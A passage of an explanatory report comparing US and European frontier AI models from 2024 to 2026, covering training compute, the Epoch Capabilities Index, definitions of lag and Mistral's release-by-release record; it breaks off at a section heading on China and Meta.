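# The gap between US and European frontier AI models in 2024 and 2025, and the growing compute, data and capital needed to close it

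## What a frontier model is made from, and who builds them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest measured capability at a given date. American companies have built every model that has ranked first in capability since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and the chips behind them. Chinese companies have followed some months behind. Europe's best-placed contender is Mistral AI, a company in Paris. In mid-2024 its strongest model trailed the best American one by a few months. By early 2026 the gap had grown to about a year and a half, by one estimate. Over the same period, the computing power, data and money that go into a leading model kept multiplying, which made catching up more expensive.

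### How a company trains a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, code and often images, and has it predict each next token. An algorithm compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and programming, but it makes a poor assistant because it only continues text.

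This stage uses text, electricity and months of chip time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts leading runs at tens of trillions of tokens and more than 100 days, but warns that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish such figures for their largest models. By contrast, Mistral says it used 3,800 Nvidia chips to train its newest model, Large 4. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the run took roughly two months.

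Post-training turns the raw model into something people can use. It once relied heavily on low-skilled human labellers, who steered the model towards useful and acceptable answers. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) describes a shift since then towards expert-made data and methods that need a lot of computing power, chiefly reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, such as a mathematics or programming problem. A checker grades the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the successful approaches more likely next time. The scarce inputs are chips, which generate the attempts, and tasks whose results a person or program can check.

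This kind of training produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length, writing out intermediate steps, before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) treats that date as a turning point in the pace of progress.

Running the finished model for users is called inference. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference with every question. Negele and colleagues note that inference needs less power at any single site than training does, but that its cost keeps rising with use. Reasoning models cost more to run because they produce many more tokens per answer. When Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one setting allowed up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, while a short direct reply might take a few hundred. The same chips can often do both training and inference, so a company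 with few chips has to choose between serving current customers and training its next model. Mistral serves the preview of Large 4 from the same infrastructure it used to train the model.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. A simple approximation covers most cases:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

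The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction (the forward pass), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations. Epoch AI also starts its estimates from two operations per connection for the forward pass.

The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on which models fall under the general-purpose rules of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute can be estimated as 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's own figure. This is just below the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission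 uses as a marker for a general-purpose model.

The formula can also be used to calculate the amount of training data from the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 500 times as much, to train Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters released in July 2024. Dividing that figure by six and by the number of parameters gives 15.6 trillion training tokens.

The formula needs an adjustment for many recent models. In a dense model such as Llama 3.1, every parameter helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, in either prediction or correction. Because the formula counts arithmetic, it should use only the active parameters, which are those used for any one token. Using the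 total would give far too high an answer.

A model's total parameter count can be a misleading guide to its training compute. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released together in April 2025, have 400 billion and 109 billion parameters, but both use 17 billion per token. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Maverick and 4.1 × 10²⁴ for Scout, so Maverick took about half the compute despite being nearly four times as large. The formula implies that Maverick was trained on roughly 22 trillion tokens and Scout on roughly 40 trillion, which accounts for the difference. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token, so putting the total into the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of twenty.

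The idle experts still take up memory on the chips that serve the model. Epoch AI finds that a mixture-of-experts model is more efficient at inference than a dense model with the same total parameters, but less efficient than a dense model the size of its active parameters alone.

When a developer keeps parameter and token counts secret, analysts can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. In Epoch AI's worked example, one V100, an older Nvidia chip capable of 125 trillion operations a second, performs 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2,500 days at 30% utilisation. If the hardware is also secret, Epoch AI may infer the compute from benchmark scores, which are weaker evidence. It labels its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 "speculative" and gives none for many other models, including Mistral Medium 3. Reinforcement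 learning adds a further error, because analysts usually apply the formula based on parameters and tokens to pre-training tokens only. The result understates the compute behind a reasoning model by an amount that outsiders can seldom check.

### The developers

The five American companies that matter most for the comparison are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI, now SpaceXAI (Grok), and Meta (Llama). The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). When Mistral launched Large 4 in October 2026, it compared the model with rivals including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 from the US and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 from China. The leading American models are mostly closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the developer's service or a partner's. The Chinese companies have released many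 of their models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

Europe produces a very small share of notable AI models. Stanford HAI counts 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and two from Europe, one French and one British. The count uses a list that Epoch AI curates by hand, with criteria such as technical advances, historical significance and citations, so it doesn't include every model. Europe's share was also small in 2024, for which Negele and colleagues give 40 American models, 15 Chinese and three European.

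Nearly every comparison uses Mistral to represent Europe because there are hardly any alternatives. Apart from Google DeepMind, it is almost the only European developer in Epoch AI's capability table, and it has trained several generations of general-purpose models from scratch at scale. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as its estimate for the original GPT-4. Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a later model in the same line, in late October 2026 after three more weeks of training, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

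The drawback is that the sample contains only one company, Mistral. If Mistral spends a year on small, cheap models for business customers, Europe appears to fall behind by a year, regardless of what its engineers could have built. Any figure for the European gap therefore partly reflects Mistral's release schedule.

Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company once talked of as Germany's national champion, gave up on frontier models and turned to software that helps organisations use AI, according to Marchandon in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*. In September 2026 it signed a merger agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose* quotes Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, as saying that the company had spent the preceding year working on specialised language models for governments and regulated industries.

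Universities and public programmes have produced a longer list of models, nearly all of them small. The European Open Source AI Index, for which Liesenfeld (2025) writes, includes Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative at 70 billion parameters, EuroLLM at 22 billion, and several at 7 billion: Salamandra from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Minerva from Sapienza University in Rome, and Teuken from the German project OpenGPT-X. These projects focus on European languages or openness, and none is a serious attempt at the frontier. Liesenfeld would rather Europe backed the most open of them. He objects that Mistral publishes its weights but keeps its training data private, and that the attention it gets comes at the expense of projects such as Apertus. His complaint about openness is fair, but it gives no reason to think a different European model would score higher.

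Other European companies work in a single medium. Black Forest Labs in Freiburg makes image generators and ElevenLabs makes synthetic speech. Stability AI in London, best known for images, also tried language models, but its Stable Beluga 2, released in 2023, was a retrained version of Meta's Llama 2. Success in speech or images is weak evidence that Europe can build a general-purpose model, so the comparisons leave these companies out.

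### Location or control

Google DeepMind is hard to classify as American or European because its headquarters are in London and its parent, Alphabet, is in California. According to the Wikipedia article *Google DeepMind*, the company began in Britain in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain division in April 2023.

The main datasets differ in how they assign DeepMind's models to countries. Epoch AI tags older models, such as Gopher and Chinchilla, as British only, and the Gemini models as both American and British. Yet it describes every frontier model since 2023 as developed in the United States. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025) counts a model for each country where its authors' institutions are located. Stanford HAI has a similar rule, so a Gemini model with authors in London should count for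 Britain as well. Yet for 2025 it credits Britain with one notable model and Google with twelve. Negele and colleagues explicitly exclude DeepMind from the European total.

The size of the gap depends on whether a model counts as European by its developer's headquarters or by its ownership. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but is US-owned. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, its Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 a month later. The margins of error overlap, so the two models were about level. If Google DeepMind counts as European, Europe had no gap to close at the end of 2025. Otherwise, Europe's best model came from Mistral and was at least several months behind.

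Having frontier laboratories in Europe has some value, because people who know how to build frontier models live in London and Paris, and some of them leave to start companies. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta's Paris laboratory. *The Talent Paradox*, a paper from the Dutch technology investor Prosus, lists DeepMind and the Paris origins of Llama among Europe's contributions to AI. But Alphabet supplies DeepMind's chips and money, and makes the final decisions about what DeepMind builds and who may use it. DeepMind's location in London therefore does not remove the dependence on US decisions that worries European governments.

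Control is therefore the better way to decide which labs count as European when asking whether Europe can keep up on its own. From here on, "European lab" means a developer headquartered in and controlled from Europe, including Britain and Switzerland. Google DeepMind counts as American, and so does Llama, regardless of where its first authors worked. The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which still needed regulators' approval in September 2026, would create a company with headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Having one of two headquarters in Berlin does not amount to control from Europe, so Aleph Alpha would no longer count as a European lab after the merger.

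## How the distance between two models is measured

To estimate how many months Mistral trails the American frontier, an analyst has to measure how capable each model is and then find when the best American model was at the level of Mistral's. Capability is hard to track over several years because benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions or tasks, stop being useful as models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks become saturated within years or even months, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the benchmark no longer separates them. Very hard benchmarks don't separate older models, which all score close to zero. Developers also report different benchmarks, so two models may have few results in common.

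### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues dealt with this using item response theory, a technique from school testing. If students sit different exams but enough of them have some exams in common, an examiner can work out which exams were harder and put all the students on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats AI models as the students and benchmarks as the exams. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and employs two of its five authors. According to its *Overview*, Epoch AI holds full rights to the index and publishes the code.

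Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, its difficulty D and its slope α. A logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, connects them to the score the model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises as capability increases around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with capabilities close to 145, but of little use for comparing models near 120 or 170.

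An algorithm estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates, training compute or prior ratings of how hard each benchmark is. If models that do well elsewhere fail a benchmark, the algorithm assigns it a high difficulty, and success on it counts for more. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index has since grown to 41 benchmarks. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, and others come from independent leaderboards or from developers, who may pick flattering ones. Epoch AI only scores models that have results on at least four benchmarks.

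The equation does not fix a scale, because expected scores stay the same if ten is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original units of Ho and colleagues, those two models scored 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4 scored 1.60, which converts to about 125. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

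Epoch AI considers the scale linear, meaning that a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this kind of reading, arguing that the modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, as they do with IQ. Comparing the index with METR's time horizon helps a little. METR, which tests AI on long tasks, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of that horizon.

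A single number also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than expected on a benchmark with images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

### How certain a score is

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each score, except for the two anchor models, whose scores are fixed at 130 and 150 by definition. The other models' intervals describe their positions relative to these anchors. Under the current method, the fit produces a range of plausible values for each model, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of that range. For earlier tables, Epoch AI used bootstrap samples. It drew benchmark scores at random from its data, with repeats, refitted the index to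 each sample and recorded how far every model moved.

Mistral Medium 3, released on 7 May 2025, shows how wide the intervals can be. An Epoch AI table whose newest models date from December 2025 gives it a score of 134.9, with an interval from 124.9 to 136.5. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the score was almost the same, at 135.3, but the interval was less than half as wide, from 132.0 to 136.5.

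These intervals reflect the scatter in the benchmark results. They don't cover biases that the benchmarks share, and Ho and colleagues think their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data, because a new benchmark or model alters the joint fit for all models. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* now lists the model's score as 133.

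### From points to months

If the frontier rises along a straight line, the conversion is a division:

lag = (frontier score on that date − model's score) / frontier points gained per month

The estimate of a year and a half for early 2026 comes from an analysis that uses a slope of about 1.25 points a month, measured from April 2024, when Epoch AI finds that progress sped up. Epoch AI's own later fit starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024 and gives 14 points a year, or just under 1.2 a month.

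The starting height comes from Epoch AI's fitted line, which stands at 141.1 on 19 December 2024. Rising from 141 at 1.25 points a month, the frontier reaches about 146.8 after 4.6 months, when Mistral released Medium 3. Epoch AI's own line gives 146.5 for that day. The lag is (146.8 − 135) / 1.25, or 9.4 months, with the earlier score of about 135, and 11.0 months with the later score of 133. The 9.4-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 12 points. By the rule of thumb about time horizons, this means a model on the frontier line could handle tasks about five times as long as Medium 3 could.

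The 11-month lag is too long because it compares a revised score with an unrevised line. Epoch AI has also lowered the scores of other models from the same period. OpenAI's o1, the best model of December 2024, had 142.7 in the September data and has 141 in Epoch AI's *o1*. Lowering the whole line by the same 1.7 points brings the lag back to 9.7 months. This correction is rough, because GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition and the line should tilt as well as drop, but it removes most of the difference. The uncertainty in Medium 3's own score matters more, since the September interval alone gives a lag of anywhere from 8 to 12 months.

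The height of the line is worth checking because the same analysis contains a misleading illustration, which equates a score of 137.5 with the frontier of February 2025. Epoch AI's line passes that score in September 2024. The illustration also contradicts the analysis's own table of lags, which puts OpenAI 1.6 months ahead of the trend in December 2024. With o1 at 142.7, the line would already have been at about 141 that month. The illustration's figure happens to match the 137.6 scored by GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but o1 was already five points higher. Dating Medium 3 from the illustration would give a lag of about five months instead of nine.

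### Three definitions of lag

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that frontier scores rise in jumps, and a trailing model rarely matches any frontier model's score exactly. An analyst can measure the lag from the release of the next frontier model above it, which gives a shorter lag, or the next one below, which gives a longer one. An analyst can also fit smooth trends and measure the distance between them. These methods give the following results for Medium 3 on its release day.

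| Reference point | Date of equal capability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Next frontier model above: o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 7.8 |
| Next frontier model below: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 10.5 |
| Frontier trend, score of 135 | late July 2024 | 9.4 |
| Frontier trend, score of 133, line not revised | early June 2024 | 11.0 |

The first two rows still hold after the revision of the scores, because Medium 3 still lies between the same two models. Epoch AI's *o1-mini* now lists that model at 135. The rows also hold whether or not the ECI is linear, since stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the order of the models or their release dates. The trend depends on the shape of the scale and on the line an analyst draws. It dates the level of 135 to late July 2024, when the best available model scored 130 and no model at 135 was available for another seven weeks. But a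 trend depends less on when one company happened to release one model. For Medium 3, the safest statement is that the gap was eight to ten and a half months.

scaling01 prefers trends and fits one to each side. Europe has too few scored models for that, but China has enough. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was 4.4 months behind by the next model above, 5.3 by the next below and 6.1 by the two trends. Epoch AI's September data later raised K3 from scaling01's preliminary 155.5 to 157.3, which still lay between the same two American models.

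A fourth choice is how large a frontier model's lead must be to count. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of bootstrap samples. This gave an average lag of four months for the first five months of 2026. Requiring the open model's central score to be strictly higher gave a lag of six months on the same data.

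All these definitions are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the frontier was at the trailing model's current level. A forward-looking lag, the time a trailing developer will need to reach today's frontier, is a forecast. scaling01's trend lines project that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch to a limited group in April 2026. The forward lag is longer than the backward one because the American trend is steeper. Lag here always means the backward-looking kind.

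### Release day and every day after

A lag also depends on the date of the comparison. After a model's release, its lag grows by one month every month, because its score stays the same while the frontier advances. Medium 3 was about nine months behind when Mistral released it in May 2025. It kept the highest score of any Mistral model in Epoch AI's data until April 2026, so by early February 2026 the lag had grown to about 18 months. Half of the year-and-a-half estimate is therefore the lag at release, and the other half is the time that had since passed without a higher-scoring successor.

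Published averages usually combine a developer's lag on release day with the wait between releases. For its comparison of the United States and China, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 and measures how long ago the best American model was last no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The average gap is seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, and includes the time between Chinese releases. If a developer releases a model every T months and is always L months behind on release day, its average lag over the calendar is L + T/2. A company with yearly releases therefore appears three months further behind than one with half-yearly releases and the same lag on release day.

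The lag on a given date matters to a government or business that has to choose from the models available then. The lag at release is better evidence of what a developer can do. Releasing a model with too few benchmark results for Epoch AI to score does not reduce either lag.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes a rival measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average with weights chosen by the company. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). AA-Briefcase, one of the most heavily weighted evaluations, consists of business projects with spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts. The model may take up to 500 turns on a task, and other AI models judge most of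 the result. About 60% of the index's weight goes to agentic evaluations like this one, in which the model carries out a job with tools or edits software instead of answering a question.

The company has the advantage of running the same tests under the same conditions for every model, whereas the ECI combines results from many sources. scaling01 objects that the index's hand-chosen weights don't reflect how hard each test is, and sees the index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability.

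Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, according to scaling01. At that time, agentic work and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by scaling01's count, and K3 was strong at coding. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. A European lab that concentrates on office work and coding could likewise appear closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI.

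Artificial Analysis replaces its tests as models improve, so its index is poorly suited to measuring change over time. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of language-model designs, warns that scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed. Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 in June 2026 with 60 points, and Mistral Large 4 has 26 on version 5.0, so the 34-point difference does not measure the gap between them. Raschka's breakdown of Large 4 is more informative: 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science.

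### Rankings by human vote

On arena websites, a visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The difference between two models' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* grants that this difference has a clear meaning, but only as a chance of winning. It doesn't measure how much more the higher-rated model can do.

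Epoch AI leaves arenas out of the ECI because its curve needs scores between 0 and 1. Arenas can rank models differently from the ECI. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came first in WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, ahead of Claude Fable 5, although the ECI had K3 several months behind. Voters can easily see whether a page looks good, but few will check a long proof or search a large program for a hidden fault. Arena results are therefore a better guide to products for the general public than to the difficult work where frontier models differ.

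### What the rankings leave out

Developers often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, who estimates its ECI at 161. No public model reached that level until 23 April. For those two months, a comparison of public models understated the American lead, unless the trailing developer also had a comparable unreleased model. Access can also end after release. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index in June, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable to users.

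Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and suggests that developers of open models may tune more aggressively. The evidence concerns open models as a group, but if it applies to Mistral, which releases many of its models with open weights, the European gap is larger than the scores indicate.

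Long agentic work is hard to test. The projects in AA-Briefcase span several simulated weeks, but a model starts each task afresh, with standard files in place of its own earlier work, so mistakes cannot build up as they would over a real project. Ho and colleagues similarly say that benchmarks in general often lack realism and cover only part of the work that has economic value.

ECI scores don't account for price or speed. Artificial Analysis reports cost separately, and the differences are large. In July 2026, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of Claude Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. A customer with a million routine tasks may reasonably choose a cheaper model that is months behind. Artificial Analysis also measures performance in French, German, Spanish and other languages separately, because its index is almost entirely in English.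 A European model could therefore be a sensible purchase for its price and language performance, even if it is far from the frontier.

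## How the gap changed from 2024 to 2026

Mistral's Large 2 was about four months behind the American frontier when it was released in July 2024. Medium 3 was about nine months behind at its release in May 2025, and Medium 3.5 was at least 15 months behind in April 2026. Large 4, released in October 2026, doesn't have an ECI score yet, but other tests suggest that it reduced the lag to roughly eight to ten months.

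### The record, release by release

Nearly all the scores in this table come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Each lag has two figures, one based on the American frontier model that scores just above the European model and the other on the one that scores just below it.

| Date | European release | ECI | Best American model at the time | ECI | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 121.0 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 11.5 or more |
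| 24 July 2024 | Large 2 | 127.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.5–4.8 |
| 18 November 2024 | Large 2, updated | 128.8 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.2–7.3 |
| 7 May 2025 | Medium 3 | 135.3 | o3 | 147.1 | 7.8–10.5 |
| 10 June 2025 | Magistral Small | 134.2 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 8.9–11.7 |
| 2 December 2025 | Large 3 | none | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 14.7–17.4 (Medium 3) |
| 5 February 2026 | no release | – | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 16.8–19.5 (Medium 3) |
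| 28 April 2026 | Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 16.3–19.5 |
| October 2026 | Large 4 | none | OpenAI model of 3 September | 166 | roughly 8–10 |

The 166 is from the mid-September version of Epoch AI's *Models*, and the lag for Large 4 is a rough conversion from another index. The lag for Mistral Large has only a lower limit because GPT-4 was already well above that model's level in March 2023, near the start of the data. An older Epoch AI table places GPT-3.5 just below that level in March 2022, which would make the upper limit almost two years.

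Europe's position improved a great deal between February and July 2024. Mistral gained 6.5 points in those five months, while the American frontier had hardly moved for a year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, which overtook it in February 2024, scored 126.5. Epoch AI finds that the longest lead since GPT-4's was o1's, which lasted a little over three months.

Because the frontier was flat, the four-month figure is also sensitive to small errors in the scores. Large 2 scored 1.3 points more than GPT-4, which was 16 months older, and Large 2's 90% interval runs from 122.6 to 129.2. If its true level was slightly below GPT-4's, the lag was 16 months. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* now gives the model 126, down from 128 on an older page, Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2*. A straight line fitted to the American non-reasoning models of the period gives a lag of about eight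 months, because the leading models of spring 2024 were below that line. The gap in points is more reliable. Large 2 was 2.5 points behind the best American model, and no later Mistral release with a score has come within seven points.

Mistral's models also fell in rank at release, a measure that doesn't depend on how the scale is spaced. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large* ranks that model third of the 43 Epoch AI tracked at its release, and Large 2 came fourth of 68. The November update came 11th of 93, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)*, and Epoch AI puts Medium 3 at 25th of 115. By the time Medium 3.5 appeared, more than 50 models in the September data had higher scores, although some are versions of the same model. Vals AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), an independent test, ranks it 32nd of 46 models overall and tenth of the 18 with open weights.

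Large 3 is the most awkward omission. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes it as the company's most capable model so far, with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. In a notice reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, Artificial Analysis gave Large 3 a score of 23 on the version of its index in use in March 2026. The older Magistral Medium 1.2 and the new Small 4, which uses only 6.5 billion parameters per token, both scored 27. Those two are reasoning models, whereas Mistral launched Large 3 as an instruction-tuned model that answers without a long reasoning stage. An ECI score for Large 3 might have shortened the lag in the December row, but it probably wouldn't have changed the overall pattern much.

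### What reasoning models did to the frontier

Epoch AI draws one line through the ten non-reasoning models that set a new record between March 2023 and February 2025, and another through the thirteen reasoning models that did so between September 2024 and June 2026. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14.

The date of the acceleration is less certain than its size. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and estimated that progress sped up by 90%. Progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and the leading developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, but reasoning models can't be the whole cause if the April date is right.

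On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, which raised the highest score from 130.0, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 136.6. This jump of 6.6 points equals about a year of progress at the old pace.

Other developers gained about six and a half points when they added reasoning, close to OpenAI's gain. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, scored 139.7 less than a month later. Mistral's Small 3.1 scored 127.7 in March 2025, and Magistral Small scored 134.2 that June. Two pairs of models are thin evidence that adding reasoning usually produces a gain of this size.

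Mistral made this gain late, and at first only on a small model. Its first reasoning model, Magistral, came nine months after o1-preview, whereas DeepSeek had taken four months. Reasoning raised Magistral Small roughly to the level of Medium 3, a larger non-reasoning model, so the best European score in Epoch AI's data didn't change. Epoch AI's *Magistral Small 1.1*, which covers the June release, gives the model a score of 133, with an interval from 124 to 135.

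Compared only with American non-reasoning models, Medium 3 was 3.0 to 4.8 months behind at its release. The models just above and below it were two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from February 2025 and December 2024. Large 2 had been 3.5 to 4.8 months behind in July 2024, when there were no reasoning models. Mistral was therefore about as close to the Americans in non-reasoning models as it had been ten months earlier, and the entire increase in its lag at release came from American reasoning models. The comparison somewhat favors Mistral, because American developers had by then moved much of their effort to reasoning models and may have worked less hard on non-reasoning models.

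### Faster frontier or slow releases

Until the trailing developer releases a new model, its lag grows by one month every month, however fast the frontier moves. When it does release one, each point of improvement makes up two months of the lag if the frontier is advancing at 6 points a year, but less than one month if it is advancing at 14.

Mistral gained 7.2 points between Medium 3 and Medium 3.5, which were released almost twelve months apart. At the reasoning pace, the frontier gains that much in about six months, so Mistral's lag at release grew from 9.4 months to 15.1 on the fitted trend. At the old pace, the frontier would have taken more than 13 months, and Mistral would have caught up a little.

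Over the longer period from Large 2 to Medium 3.5, Mistral improved by 8.5 points a year, faster than the American frontier had moved before reasoning models. Extending the non-reasoning line to 28 April 2026 gives 143.0, half a point above Medium 3.5, so Mistral would have been less than a month behind if the frontier had kept its old pace. But this calculation understates the gap, because Medium 3.5 is itself a reasoning model and would have scored lower without the methods that sped up the frontier.

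To keep the same lag as Large 2, Mistral would have needed a score of about 155 in April 2026, more than 12 points above its actual score. It would have had to improve nearly twice as fast as it did.

Slow releases also made the gap look larger. The ECI-based estimate of Mistral's lag rose from 4.6 months in July 2024 to 17.8 months in February 2026. These are the lowest and highest values in the estimate, and only the February figure includes a long wait after a release.

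Assuming Mistral improved steadily between Medium 3 and Medium 3.5, releasing each improvement immediately would have given it a best model scoring about 140.9 in early February 2026. The reasoning line passed that score in mid-December 2024, so the lag would have been just under 14 months. By this estimate, about four of the 13 months came from the wait between releases and about nine from Mistral improving more slowly than the frontier. The wait would account for less if most of the gain came from a training run in early 2026, because Mistral would then have had less to release earlier.

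American developers also release more often. Between September 2024 and June 2026, they set a new record thirteen times, or about every seven weeks. Mistral raised its own best score in Epoch AI's data three times in the same period, with the Large 2 update, Medium 3 and Medium 3.5.

### Six to twelve months, or a year and a half

In their report for the research institutes RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele and colleagues estimated that Europe was 6 to 12 months behind in late 2025. The ECI-based estimate for February 2026 is 17.8 months. The later date explains at most two or three months of the difference.

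The definition of lag explains more of the difference between the estimates of 6 to 12 months and a year and a half. Mistral Medium 3's lag was well within 6 to 12 months at release, but by December 2025 the wait for a successor had increased it to between 14.7 and 17.4 months, which is closer to the second estimate.

The choice of index also matters. Epoch AI has no score for Magistral Medium, the larger version of Mistral's first reasoning model, so the figure of 17.8 months is best read as an upper estimate for the winter of 2025–26. If reasoning improved Medium 3 as much as it improved Small 3.1, a reasoning version would have scored about 142, which would have been about 11 months behind the trend in early December 2025 and 13 months behind in early February. This score is a guess from two small models and may be too high, since Medium 3.5 reached only 142.5 the following spring. But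 Artificial Analysis rated Magistral Medium 1.2 above Large 3, so Mistral probably had a better model than Medium 3 by that winter.

Medium 3.5, released in April, provides clearer evidence because it is a reasoning model with an ECI score and its lag doesn't include any waiting time. On the trend, it was 15.1 months behind, with a 90% interval of about 13 to 17 months. Even the low end is above 12 months, so the 6-to-12-month range was out of date by the spring of 2026.

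### China and Meta faced the same frontier

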